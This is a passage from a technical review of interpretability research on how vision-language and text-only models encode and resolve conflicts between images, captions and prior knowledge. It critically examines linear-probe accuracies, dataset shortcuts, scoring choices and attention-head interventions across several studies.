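CUB-Color is the most similar of the five datasets to the coloured shapes, and its lower probe accuracy probably has to do with perception. A bird's main colour is harder to judge than a drawn circle's, and Qwen2.5-VL named it correctly for only 59.4% of the inconsistent pairs. When the model misperceives the colour, the experimenter's label may not match what the model perceived, and if that happens often, no probe can get close to 100% accuracy.

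Hua and colleagues also found that the consistency probes always peaked at a later layer than the class probes. They suggest that the models first encode each input and then compare the two. This makes sense, because a model has to have both classes before it can compare them, and a linear probe cannot reliably detect a mismatch from two classes that are merely added together. But the peak layer is an unreliable measure when accuracy is nearly flat across layers. On about 2,500 test pairs, an accuracy of 99% has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so chance could move the peak by several layers. It would be better to compare the first layers at which the probes reached, say, 90% accuracy.

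### Classes that the probe has not seen

In the held-out-label test described earlier, Hua and colleagues trained each consistency probe on two of three groups of classes. Seen pairs have both labels from the training groups, and unseen pairs have both from the held-out group. Mixed pairs have one label from a training group and one from the held-out group, so they are always inconsistent.

Accuracy on seen pairs rose across the layers to nearly 100%, except on CUB-Color. Accuracy on unseen pairs started higher than accuracy on seen pairs, matched it in the middle layers, and fell slightly below it towards the end. Accuracy on mixed pairs started at 0% and was still very low in the early layers.

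The mixed pairs are all inconsistent, so their distribution differs from that of the training data. Hua and colleagues suspect that the pairs scored so badly because this difference biased the probe towards calling them consistent. This can only be part of the explanation, because the mix of pairs in a test set can't create a bias in the probe, only reveal it.

The way the classes were divided may have created the bias. Suppose there are 300 consistent and 300 inconsistent pairs, spread evenly over many classes. A consistent pair has only one class, so two-thirds of these pairs, or 200, fall in the training groups. An inconsistent pair has two classes, and both must be in the training groups. That is true of only about 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of them, or 133. The full division looks like this:

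| Kind of pair | Consistent | Inconsistent | Accuracy of always answering "consistent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 200 | 133 | 60% |
| Unseen | 100 | 33 | 75% |
| Mixed | 0 | 133 | 0% |

In the earliest layers, the last token carries almost no information about either input. The best a probe can do there is always predict "consistent", the more common training label. It would score 0% on mixed pairs and do better on unseen pairs than on seen ones, as Hua and colleagues found. They don't say whether they rebalanced the pairs after dividing the classes. If they didn't, the curves should start near 60% for seen pairs and 75% for unseen pairs.

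This would also raise the baseline for accuracy on unseen pairs from 50% to about 75%. If the curves for seen and unseen pairs met at 80%, that would be weak evidence of a general signal. The late layers provide stronger evidence, because accuracy there is close to 100% on seen pairs and only slightly lower on unseen pairs, so it must be well above 75% on both. Balanced accuracy would have avoided the problem.

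The small drop on unseen pairs suggests that the probe relies more on class-specific signals in the last layers. These could be agreement units like those described earlier, one for each class. A probe trained on dogs and cats would learn nothing about the unit for horses, so it would label a horse with a true caption inconsistent, but it would also correctly label a horse captioned "dog" inconsistent. If late probes work this way, their errors on unseen pairs should be mostly false alarms, and their accuracy on mixed pairs should be high. Hua and colleagues do not report results for unseen consistent and inconsistent pairs separately, and they comment on mixed pairs only for the early layers.

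In the middle layers, the probes did about as well on unseen classes as on seen ones. Class-specific units would not explain this result. A general mismatch feature would, but so would the by-product of rescaling described earlier, because it also applies to new labels.

### Why the two studies differ

LLaVA-OneVision-7B appears in both studies, so differences between models cannot be the whole explanation. The experiments differ in several other ways:

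| | Nguyen and colleagues | Hua and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Drawn shapes in eight colours | Photographs with 10 to 100 classes |
| Consistent captions | No colour, the right colour, or a colour for another shape | The right class |
| Activations | Attention output, MLP output and residual stream | Hidden state of each layer |
| Labels in the main test | Absent from training | Present in training |
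| Middle layers | High accuracy from layer 10 | Accuracy still rising |
| Last layers | Lower accuracy for the attention output | Nearly 100%, with a small drop for unseen classes |

The seemingly conflicting findings about when the signal appears may be compatible. Nguyen and colleagues report the layer at which accuracy becomes high, while Hua and colleagues report that accuracy keeps rising through the final layer. If accuracy reached 95% at layer 10 and 99% at layer 28, both descriptions would fit.

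If the signal does appear later for photographs, one reason may be that the model needs more layers to recognise one of 100 kinds of object than one of eight plain colours. The list of options could also delay the comparison, because it includes the name of the picture's class. The model may first match the picture to that name and only then compare the name with the caption.

The results may differ in the last layers because the two studies probed different activations. Nguyen and colleagues report a decline only for the attention output, while Hua and colleagues used the hidden state, which normally means the residual stream. A conflict signal can persist in the residual stream after the attention layers stop adding it.

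The test labels may contribute too. Nguyen and colleagues tested only on new colours, so their curves are most comparable to Hua and colleagues' curves for unseen classes, which also drop in the last layers. Both declines could reflect a shift in those layers from a general conflict signal to more specific ones. This is speculative, since the declines occurred in different activations. Running the probes for both sites on both datasets, with the same model, would help to settle it.

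The two probes may also detect slightly different things. A probe could succeed on Hua and colleagues' data by detecting that two different classes are present. Nguyen and colleagues' probe had a harder task because their captions about another shape guard against that shortcut.

### Earlier results from text-only models

A late decline had already appeared in language models without vision. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) studied conflicts between a model's parametric knowledge and a passage in its prompt. They first asked the model a question without a passage and recorded its answer. They then gave it a passage that either supported or contradicted that answer, and trained a logistic regression on the last token's activation to tell the two cases apart.

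For Llama3-8B, the probe's accuracy was at chance in the early layers, began to rise around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% at layer 14 of 32. After that, it fell slightly for the hidden state and much more for the attention and MLP outputs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the late attention and MLP layers add no further information about the conflict to the residual stream. They found the same trend in Llama2-7B, and a companion paper, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024), describes it too. Nguyen and colleagues also report a decline for the attention output, but not for the MLP output.

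Zhao and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory. It improved until layer 16, two layers after the conflict probe peaked, and they conclude that the model chooses a source after it detects the conflict. The gap is small, and the two probes used different data and labels, so the second may have peaked later only because its task was harder.

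These results may also depend on how the researchers made the conflicts. NQSwap, the dataset behind the main results, replaces the correct answer in its passages with another name, which may not fit the rest of the passage. A probe could detect the mismatch without using the model's prior, much as a caption probe could detect the wrong article in "a orange circle".

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), a more recent study of text-only models, trained logistic probes at every layer on matched conflicting and consistent versions of a text, with a separate dataset for each type of conflict. The layer at which conflicts became decodable depended on how complex their meaning was. The same could apply to VLMs, where a wrong colour may be easier to detect than a wrong relationship between two objects.

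### Models that also take audio

In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models a sentence, a picture and a sound that all disagreed. For example, the sentence might describe a squawking bird while the picture shows a vehicle and the sound comes from a musical instrument. They asked the models, "Which option best describes what this example is mainly about?" and gave three options, each matching one input.

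Eight of the ten models gave the picture's answer more than half the time, up to 82% for Gemini 3 Flash. The other two, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, gave the text's answer 52% of the time. No model gave the sound's answer more than 21% of the time. When the researchers removed the sound, every model gave the picture's answer more often than the text's, including the two that had mostly followed the text. Adding a third input can therefore change which of the other two a model follows.

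The researchers then trained linear probes on the last token's activation in six open models to predict which input each model would follow, and so how it would resolve the conflict. The probes could not learn to tell whether a conflict was present, because every example contained one. For each model, the researchers collected 1,000 examples for each favoured input, 3,000 in total, and used 300 of them for testing.

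In the first 30% of the layers, accuracy was between about 30% and 55%. Chance is 33% with three equally common answers, and the standard error on 300 examples is under 3 points, so 55% is clearly above chance. Probes can therefore weakly predict the coming choice from some early layers, although Yan and colleagues call accuracy in this range near chance. Accuracy rose sharply in every model between 40% and 70% of the way through, for example from about 50% to 90% in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. It fell after 80% of the layers, by 12 points in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and 3 points in Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5.

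The model's choice becomes harder to read just before the model makes it, probably because of what the probe's labels represent. The options appeared in random order, and near the output the last token mainly has to encode which option comes next. The probe, however, has to predict whether that option came from the text, the picture or the sound. Predicting this from the option also requires information about which input each option matched in that example. Yan and colleagues similarly suggest that the last layers compress the activations into a form suited to the output.

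*EgoArgus* (2026), which adapts their method to four VLMs, supports this explanation. Its probes predict the model's final probabilities for the four answer options, with no reference to which input each option matches. In InternVL3.5-4B, probe accuracy jumped from 60% to 96% at layer 25 of 36 and peaked at 99% at layer 34. In Qwen3.5-2B, the answer was only weakly decodable up to layer 15 but much easier to decode at layer 16. When the probe's target is the output itself, there is no reason for accuracy to fall before the last few layers.

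Yan and colleagues also report that the signal appears earlier in larger models, since it rose earliest in Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5. But these are also the two models that favoured text, so the early rise may have more to do with this bias than with their size. Size is also ambiguous, since Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

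The researchers also used the probes to detect hallucinations on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in a picture. They kept only the questions whose correct answer was "no" and measured how strongly the probe predicted that the model would follow the text. This score separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 87% to 99% in three models, while a probe on the first layer was at chance. On these questions, a hallucination is just the answer "yes". The researchers compared their probes with random guessing and the first-layer probe, but not with the model's own probability of answering "yes", so the probes may add little information beyond the model's output.

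### Medical images and larger models

In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment on medical images. They added misleading sentences to questions about radiology images and trained two logistic probes on the activations of Hulu-Med 4B at the answer position. One predicted whether the input contained a conflict, and reached an AUC above 97% around layers 17 to 21, roughly halfway through the model. The other predicted whether the model would follow the misleading text, and peaked three to five layers later. This order matches what Zhao and colleagues found in text-only models. When training a conflict probe of this kind, the inputs without a conflict need an equivalent true sentence, because otherwise the probe can succeed by detecting the extra sentence.

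Tang and colleagues could linearly decode conflicts in reasoning VLMs of 7 and 11 billion parameters, but none of the studies described here trained a conflict-detection probe on a larger VLM. In their later study of source monitoring, Hua and colleagues tested 11 models with up to 32 billion parameters on mismatched pictures and captions. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B almost always reported the input they were asked about, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones. The probes in that study distinguished image tokens from text tokens, so we can't tell from them whether conflicts are easier to decode in the models that handle them better.

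## Probing for conflict while a model reasons step by step

A reasoning model writes hundreds of tokens before it answers, and a contradiction in its inputs may matter for only a few of them. Tang and colleagues therefore trained probes on every token of the reasoning. They used Llama-3.2V-11B and two models derived from Qwen2.5-VL, R1-Onevision-7B and Ocean-R1-7B.

### Objective and effective conflict

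The paper distinguishes two kinds of conflict. An objective conflict exists when two of the model's three sources (the picture, the prompt and the parametric prior) support incompatible facts. It depends only on the input and the prior. An effective conflict exists at step t of the reasoning if the model relies on incompatible facts at that step.

Suppose a model receives the blue circle with the caption "red". The objective conflict exists from the start. There is no effective conflict while the model writes "the shape has no corners", but there may be one when it writes "the circle is red". An objective conflict may also never become effective during a response. For each model, between 78% and 90% of responses contained at least one effective conflict.

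The researchers inferred effective conflict from the model's written reasoning because nobody can directly observe which facts a model relies on, and this affects what they can conclude from their probes.

### Prompts and labels

The dataset has 7,522 reasoning traces, about 2,500 per model. Every input contains one main type of objective conflict, and each type has its own source and style of prompt:

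- **Vision-text:** about 1,000 photographs from PhD-icc, part of a benchmark for visual hallucination. A closed model listed facts about each picture, then wrote a misleading description of 80 to 150 words and an open-ended question. In one example, the picture shows a horse-drawn tram and the text describes an electric bus on fire.
- **Vision-prior:** 750 AI-generated pictures from PhD-ccs that defy common sense, such as a boat sailing on desert sand. The prompt tells the model to describe the picture, analyse the context, reason from the evidence and then conclude.
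- **Prior-text:** questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. After the question comes "Is it because of the following reasons?" and a list of wrong answers. The picture plays no role.

GPT-5 then split each response into short checkable claims, or spans, and gave each span one of four labels. A "supported" claim is correct. A vision-prior conflict is a claim that contradicts the picture because the model relied on its prior, and a prior-text conflict is a claim based on a false assumption from the prompt. The broader vision-text label covers any span that reflects a mismatch between picture and prompt. Every token in a span gets that span's label, and tokens outside the spans count as having no conflict.

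Two of the three conflict labels therefore mark mistakes. If a model notices that all the listed reasons are false and rejects them, its claims are labeled "supported", even though the contradiction may have shaped its reasoning throughout. Nguyen and colleagues' labels, by contrast, depended only on whether the picture and caption disagreed.

GPT-5 also had to guess why a model made a mistake. For one picture of blue apples, the model's reasoning mentions blue among the colours of the fruit but then describes the apples as red. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the prior overriding the picture, but the model may instead have failed to connect the blue it detected with the apples. The text alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

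The prior-text labels have a similar problem. The researchers used TruthfulQA's correct answers to represent the models' prior knowledge, without first checking how each model answered the questions unprompted by the wrong answers. If a model already answered with the misconception, the prompt's wrong answers agreed with its prior. Zhao and colleagues avoided this in their text-only study by recording the model's own answer before they added a passage.

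Three annotators checked a random 10% of the spans. Agreement among the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.87 for the labels and 0.91 for the boundaries. Tang and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed with GPT-5.

### From single tokens to whole traces

The researchers scored each probe in three ways: on all tokens, on only the tokens inside annotated spans, and on whole spans, with each span given the highest score of any of its tokens. The table gives the range of AUCs (in per cent) for the linear probes on the three models. Each column shows how well the probes separate one class from the other three.

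| Scoring | No conflict | Vision-prior | Prior-text | Vision-text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 81.7–88.7 | 86.3–90.6 | 92.0–96.9 | 94.5–94.9 |
| Tokens inside spans | 76.8–79.6 | 82.5–86.7 | 90.0–90.8 | 95.2–97.6 |
| Highest score in each span | 93.2–95.0 | 93.4–95.9 | 98.4–98.6 | 97.2–98.8 |

The headline figures of 93.2% to 98.8% come from the last row. Recall at a 10% false-positive rate was 76.9% to 97.8% by that measure and 50.0% to 94.4% on all tokens.

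For the no-conflict class, the AUC was 5 to 9 points lower inside spans than on all tokens. Words outside the spans, such as "let me start by", are easy to recognise as no conflict because they make no claim. Part of the accuracy on all tokens therefore probably comes from telling claims apart from filler, which is easier than telling a true claim from a conflicting one.

A confusion matrix shows the weakness on single tokens. The probe missed 46.6% of conflict tokens, including 67.1% of the vision-prior ones, and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the other tokens. This false-alarm rate matters for a monitor because conflict tokens are so rare. When the probe flagged a conflict token, it identified the type correctly 99.4% of the time for prior-text, 94.8% for vision-text and 80.7% for vision-prior.

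Tang and colleagues also classified each trace by the type of conflict that the probe flagged most often in it. This identified every prior-text trace correctly for R1-Onevision and Llama. The two types that involve the image were harder to tell apart. In R1-Onevision, 25.1% of vision-text traces were misclassified as vision-prior, and in Llama, 14.7% of vision-prior traces were misclassified as vision-text.

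The probes worked best around layers 15 to 22 of 28 in the 7B models and less well after that. In Llama, which has 40 layers, they still worked very well at layer 39, almost at the output. The researchers nevertheless describe a common "conflict encoding stage" at about 70–80% of each model's depth.

As further evidence of a common stage, they measure the share of attention heads whose output exceeds a fixed size. This share differed most between conflict tokens and other tokens near the layers where the probes did well. But conflict tokens had fewer active heads than other tokens in the 7B models and more in Llama. Because the difference changes direction between models, it is weak evidence for a shared mechanism. It could also arise because claims contain different kinds of words from the rest of the text.

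### Are the types of conflict disentangled?

Tang and colleagues' comparison of linear and MLP probes is also their evidence that conflicts are "explicitly disentangled". These are the AUCs for the highest score in each span (in per cent, linear probe first):

| Model | No conflict | Vision-prior | Prior-text | Vision-text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision-7B | 93.2 / 97.3 | 94.2 / 94.5 | 98.6 / 93.2 | 97.3 / 99.1 |
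| Ocean-R1-7B | 95.0 / 99.2 | 95.9 / 96.5 | 98.6 / 95.3 | 98.8 / 98.4 |
| Llama-3.2V-11B | 93.9 / 97.2 | 93.4 / 94.5 | 98.4 / 93.4 | 97.2 / 97.8 |

The two probes perform similarly on conflicts that involve the image. As with single tokens, the linear probe does better on prior-text conflicts and the MLP does better on the no-conflict class. The gaps are wider in recall, at about 10 to 15 points for prior-text conflicts and 10 to 13 for no conflict. The no-conflict class matters most for conflict detection because results on it show whether the probe can distinguish conflict from no conflict.

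Even a perfect linear probe would not show that the types of conflict are disentangled, in the sense that the model represents each type separately. For example, activations might have two coordinates, with tokens without conflict at (0, 0), vision-text conflicts at (2, 1) and vision-prior conflicts at (2, −1). A line can separate each group from the other two, but both kinds of conflict have the same first coordinate, so an intervention that reduced it would affect both. The confusion between these types in whole traces suggests some overlap of this kind, and Tang and colleagues describe the representations as partly shared.

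A direct test would measure the angles between the average shifts for each type of conflict. Testing inputs with two conflicts at once, such as a misleading description of a picture that defies common sense, would also help. If the types are disentangled, adding the second conflict should barely change the probe's score for the first.

### A different prompt for each conflict

Because each type of conflict comes from its own source, a probe can identify the type by recognising the prompt. Traces that answer TruthfulQA questions cover different subjects from traces that describe pictures. They also differ in length, with Llama's vision-text traces averaging 1,769 tokens and its prior-text traces 239.

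The published counts allow a rough estimate of the AUC a probe could reach with this shortcut. In R1-Onevision's data, TruthfulQA traces contain about 23% of the tokens that are not prior-text conflicts. Suppose a probe gives every token in a TruthfulQA trace a score of 1 and every token elsewhere a score of 0. A prior-text conflict token then scores higher than 77% of the tokens that are not prior-text conflicts and ties with the remaining 23%. Since AUC counts a tie as half, the probe's AUC is 77% + 11.5%, or about 88%, without any information about which claims are in conflict.

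The table compares this shortcut with the linear probe's AUC on all tokens (in per cent). For the no-conflict class, the shortcut ranks the sources by how often they produce conflict tokens.

| Class | R1-Onevision, source alone | R1-Onevision, probe | Ocean-R1, source alone | Ocean-R1, probe | Llama, source alone | Llama, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-prior | 86 | 86.3 | 89 | 90.6 | 95 | 90.5 |
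| Prior-text | 88 | 92.0 | 91 | 94.2 | 96 | 96.9 |
| Vision-text | 78 | 94.8 | 72 | 94.9 | 60 | 94.5 |
| No conflict | 65 | 81.7 | 66 | 83.0 | 68 | 88.7 |

These estimates use averages over the whole dataset and assume that each type of conflict label occurs only in traces from its own source, which is probably not quite true. Even so, by these estimates, recognising the source would nearly match the probe's AUC for vision-prior and prior-text conflicts, and in Llama it would do better than the probe on vision-prior conflicts. An AUC of 92% for prior-text conflicts is much less informative when the baseline is 88% instead of 50%.

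The vision-text and no-conflict results, and recall in the 7B models, are well above what a probe could achieve by recognising the source alone. At a 10% false-positive rate, such a probe would find about 43% of R1-Onevision's prior-text conflict tokens, while the actual probe found 75.1%. The probes must therefore detect some difference between conflict tokens and other tokens from the same source. However, a probe that recognises prompts would be expected to identify conflict types near-perfectly, as these probes did.

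In an appendix, Tang and colleagues respond to the concern that their results might be artefacts of how they built the data. They point out that the pattern is similar in three models from two families. But all three models received the same kinds of prompt, and GPT-5 labelled all their responses, so a shortcut in the data would be available in every model. The researchers don't report a test on a new source or a control task.

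*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) shows how serious this problem can be. Its probes distinguished types of reasoning in a language model with 100% accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance once everything linearly predictable from the source, the number of answer options and the response length was removed. The same correction could not settle the question for Tang and colleagues' conflict types, because each type has only one source. Removing what the source predicts would also remove any real difference between the types.

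A better control would use consistent versions of the same prompts: the tram with an accurate description, red apples with the same four-step instructions, and a TruthfulQA question followed by true reasons. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* uses this design with text-only models, and its probes still reached AUCs above 85% for most types of conflict in the middle to late layers. The experimenter could also run a simpler check without new data by training and testing a separate probe within each source, where recognising the prompt would not help.

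### Labels from the written answer

Within a source, a probe might still be detecting the words the model is writing. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading those words, so some of them must predict the label. In the tram example, the probe flags words such as "electric" and "fire" while the model is rejecting the false description. It could be responding to the contradiction between the description and the picture, or to a passage that repeats the description and then disputes it. For prior-text conflicts, a probe could detect wording copied from the list of wrong answers.

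Tang and colleagues use the activation that the model computes just before it writes each token, so at the start of a claim, the probe can't read the claim from earlier text. But their counts imply that conflict spans average about 2.5 to 6.6 tokens, depending on the model and the type of conflict, so most conflict tokens come after the claim has begun, when the probe could read part of it. The Llama results are even harder to interpret because the probe uses layer 39, and activations so near the output mostly encode the next word.

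The appendices contain no text-only baseline. Such a baseline matters because, in Ben-Levi and colleagues' mirage experiments, word counts outperformed the probes until the researchers used matched pairs. Here, the baseline could be a classifier that receives the written reasoning up to each token, but not the image or the activations.

A stronger control for conflicts that involve the picture would be to run the model over the same finished trace about the apples again, this time with a picture in which the apples are red. The text would be unchanged, but the claim "the apples are red" would now be true. A probe that responds only to the text would give almost the same score both times, so a fall in the score would mean that the signal depends on the picture.

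Another approach is to predict what the model has not yet written. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered a step in the reasoning of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a text-only model, and used probes on activations from before, at and after that step to predict whether the model would bypass the error or carry it forward. On balanced data, the probes were 13 to 29 points more accurate than always guessing the most common class. A similar probe for image-text conflicts would use activations at the token just before a claim to predict whether the claim will follow the image.

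### Taking the highest score in a span

The main AUCs also depend on knowing where each claim begins and ends. GPT-5 found these boundaries after the response was complete, and its instructions favoured extracting too many claims over too few. A monitor running during generation would have only the token scores, which are less accurate.

Taking a maximum also tends to give longer spans higher scores. If each token independently had a 10% chance of a high score for reasons unrelated to conflict, a two-token span would have a 19% chance of containing at least one such token, and a six-token span would have a 47% chance. If conflicting claims tend to be longer than supported ones, the maximum will partly measure length. Tang and colleagues don't compare the lengths of the two kinds of claim.

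Their formula scores a span by the highest probability that the probe assigns, at any token in the span, to the span's true type of conflict. Calculating an AUC, however, requires a score for every type on every span, including spans with a different type of conflict or none. The researchers presumably took a separate maximum for each class, but if they used the formula as written, the true label would have influenced the score.

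Locating a problem within a reasoning trace can be much harder than detecting that one exists. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil and Belkhiter (2026) tested probes on reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. None of the probes was more accurate at locating the step where the reasoning failed than a rule that used only the length of the trace. For the 4B model, even a probe trained to find that step did not beat the rule in any of ten runs.

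A fairer test of conflict probes would take the maximum probe score over whole sentences or fixed-length windows, including passages without any annotated claim. It would also compare the probe with a rule based only on the length of the trace and the position within it, since a prompt that fixes the order of steps may make conflicts more common in some parts of the response.

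## Whether the model uses the signal that the probe reads

An accurate conflict probe suggests an argument about how the model reaches its answer:

1. At some layer, a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates separates inconsistent pairs from consistent ones.
2. The layers above receive the same activation, so they could compute the same sum.
3. Therefore, the conflict signal influences the answer.

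The probing results support the first premise for a few models and datasets. The second premise is also sound, because attention and MLP layers begin by taking weighted sums of the rescaled residual stream, and one row of weights that matched the probe's would be enough to read the signal. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises concern only what later layers could do. The argument also needs a premise that some later component responds to the signal in a way that changes the scores of the candidate answers.

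Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first, c, is the strength of the evidence for the picture's answer over the caption's, and the second, m, is 1 if the picture and caption conflict and 0 otherwise. In one model the log-odds of the picture's answer are 2c, and in another they are 2c − 3m. A probe can read m perfectly in both models, but changing m affects the log-odds only in the second. A correlation between m and the answer wouldn't show that the model uses m, because a blurry picture could weaken both the evidence and the conflict signal. The experimenter has to change m while holding c fixed and see whether the log-odds change.

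### Detection without resolution

Nguyen and colleagues compared their probe's score with how decisively LLaVA-OneVision-7B chose between the two colours, measured as the probability of the picture's answer minus the probability of the caption's. This difference runs from −1 to 1. Near 0, where the two answers were about equally probable, the probe's score was high and varied little. Near either end, scores were lower on average and more spread out. High scores still occurred across the whole range, from near-equal probabilities to a strong preference for either input. The researchers conclude that detecting a conflict can be decoupled from resolving it.

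The spread of outcomes is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A conflict signal indicates that two answers differ, not which one is right, so it could not determine the choice by itself even if the model used it. The model might use the signal only to become less confident, which would explain why high probe scores went with hesitation. But the same pattern would appear if the model never used the signal. When the circle's colour is poorly represented, the model should be confident in the caption's answer and a probe should have trouble detecting the mismatch, so low scores would go with confidence.

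Nguyen and colleagues also measured the last token's attention to the caption's colour word and to the image. They compared average attention patterns between conflicts and consistent pairs, and then, among conflicts only, between answers that followed the image and answers that followed the text. The two comparisons picked out mostly different attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. For attention to the colour word, the difference between conflicts and consistent pairs peaked in earlier layers than the difference between the two kinds of answer.

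This order fits the idea that the model detects a conflict and then resolves it. However, most of these heads come after layer 15, and the probes were already accurate at layer 10, so those heads can't have first made the conflict decodable, though they may respond to it. Attention weights also don't reliably measure influence, because a head can attend strongly to a word and copy little from it. Nguyen and colleagues call this evidence correlational and say that causal tests are still needed.

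The photographs that Hua and colleagues used provide better evidence for separating detection from resolution. Qwen2.5-VL was far worse at reporting the image on CIFAR-10 than on Pascal VOC, although probes recognised nearly all the conflicts in both datasets, so a missing conflict signal can't explain the gap.

A model may not need to detect a conflict between image and text to resolve it. The formula that Barua and colleagues fitted to four small models adds up the evidence from each input and has no term for conflict. A model that worked this way could contain a conflict signal that didn't affect the sum.

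### Which input dominates the activations

Hua and colleagues looked for a better predictor of the answer in how the activations cluster. They used K-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the activations for a dataset's inconsistent pairs into as many clusters as there are classes. The image dominates if pictures of dogs end up together whatever their captions say, and the caption dominates if the pairs are grouped by caption instead.

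They scored the match between clusters and labels with the V-measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when each cluster contains a single class and each class falls in a single cluster. They then subtracted the score for the misleading input from the score for the input the question asked about. When Qwen2.5-VL was asked about the image, the difference was 0.567 on Pascal VOC and −0.277 on CIFAR-100, where the model's accuracy was low. Across all combinations of model, dataset and question, the difference at the last layer correlated with accuracy (r = 0.94).

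The correlation is striking but partly expected, because activations at the last layer mostly encode the answer the model is about to give. If a model answers "dog" whenever the picture shows a dog, its activations there will cluster by picture, whatever process led to the answer. A strong correlation in the middle layers, before the answer has formed, would be better evidence that the balance between image and text causes the choice.

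### Attention heads that change the answer

Hua and colleagues then intervened on the model. They multiplied the output of one attention head at the last token by a constant between −10 and 10, left everything else alone, and recorded the answers. They searched for influential heads in Qwen2.5-VL using 100 inconsistent pairs from Pascal VOC, each with a question about the image and a question about the caption. Three heads illustrate the types they found:

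- L11H14 (head 14 in layer 11) is a "router head". Amplifying it favours whichever input the question asks about.
- L19H26 is an "image promotion head", which favours the image's answer whatever the question.
- L13H26 is a "caption promotion head", which does the same for the caption.

The table shows the unmodified model's accuracy on inconsistent pairs (in per cent) and the change in percentage points when each head's output is multiplied by 10.

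| Head | Question about | Pascal VOC | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet100 | CUB-Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | image | 91.7 | 34.5 | 31.4 | 88.3 | 59.4 |
| Unmodified | caption | 86.0 | 98.3 | 98.4 | 86.6 | 78.1 |
| L11H14 | image | +3.5 | +9.9 | +9.1 | +3.0 | +1.4 |
| L11H14 | caption | +6.3 | −0.2 | −0.8 | +1.6 | −4.9 |
| L19H26 | image | +4.6 | +12.9 | +10.1 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
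| L19H26 | caption | −31.0 | −7.7 | −9.4 | −18.6 | −34.6 |
| L13H26 | image | −18.3 | −9.7 | −7.0 | −18.0 | −19.1 |
| L13H26 | caption | +10.3 | +1.0 | +0.4 | +8.6 | +17.5 |

The results on Pascal VOC probably overstate the heads' effect, because the researchers chose the heads for their effect on that dataset. The other four datasets are a fairer test, and both promotion heads had the expected effect on all of them. The router head mostly did too, except for captions on CUB-Color. But Qwen2.5-VL was still wrong about the image in more than half the CIFAR-10 cases after the researchers amplified the image head tenfold, so no single head explains that failure.

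Multiplying a head's output by 10 shows that the head can change the answer, but it doesn't show how much the head contributes at its normal strength. Turning a head down is more informative about its normal role. Turning down router heads tended to make the answers switch at random between the two inputs, which suggests that the model normally relies on these heads to follow the question.

These results show that the heads affect how the model resolves a conflict, but not that the model uses the conflict signal. A head that always promotes the image's answer doesn't need to detect a conflict, and a router head needs only information about what the question asks. An experimenter could test whether a head uses the signal by removing it from the head's input and checking whether the head's output changes.

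*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) comes closer to this, though it studies conflicts between an image and the model's prior. It traces the resolution of these conflicts to a few attention heads in the upper layers and finds that the model recruits them specifically for conflicts, not for every image. In these experiments, attention pushes the output towards the image, while the MLPs push it towards the prior. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, by contrast, the image's answer prevails unless a small set of attention heads injects the prior. That paper's interventions cover only the last token, so it may underestimate the role of components that act earlier in the sequence.

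*Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* studies images contradicted by text, using the CLEVR-CONFLICT dataset. LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image in 9.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7%. Replacing MLP outputs in the layers where the models commit to an answer reversed 73.3% of Qwen's text-following answers but only 23.4% of LLaVA's. However, Qwen gave fewer text-following answers to begin with. If every answer that didn't follow the image followed the text, the intervention changed about 14% of all Qwen's answers and 21% of LLaVA's.

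According to the paper, these MLPs enforce language priors only when conflicting text has activated them. They might be responding to the conflict, or only to the text's answer. Giving the model the same text with a matching image would help distinguish the two, because this would remove the conflict while keeping the text's answer.

### Information that is readable before it matters

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tests whether information that a probe can read affects the model's answer. It uses 197 pairs of pictures, each with a normal picture and a version edited to change a familiar count, such as an ostrich with two legs and one with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the right count for 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones.

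The true count was often decodable anyway. The researchers trained a small neural network at each layer to read the count from the last token. In 49.8% of the cases where the model gave the familiar count instead of the true one, the probe at some intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above 50%. For the 7B version, this happened in 62.5% of cases. (These were MLP probes, so the results don't show that the count was linearly decodable.)

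They then measured whether a change in the probe's reading went with a change in the output. For each pair, they calculated how far the edit moved the probe's score towards the new count and how far it moved the model's own score. In layers 12 to 23 of the 3B model, the shift in the probe's score barely predicted the shift in the model's score, with a regression slope of 0.12. In layers 24 to 35, the slope was 0.88. The 7B model and a LLaVA model also showed a strong relationship only in later layers.

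To test causation, Zhou and colleagues ran the 3B model on the normal picture but replaced the last token's activation at one layer with the activation from the edited picture. At the output of the last layer, this swap reproduces the edited picture's scores exactly, so the shift of 0.301 logits there is the full effect of the edit. Swapping the activation after layer 26 shifted the scores by 0.067 logits, or 22% of the full effect, and swapping it after layer 27 shifted them by 0.223, or 74%. Almost all of the increase came from the attention step in layer 27.

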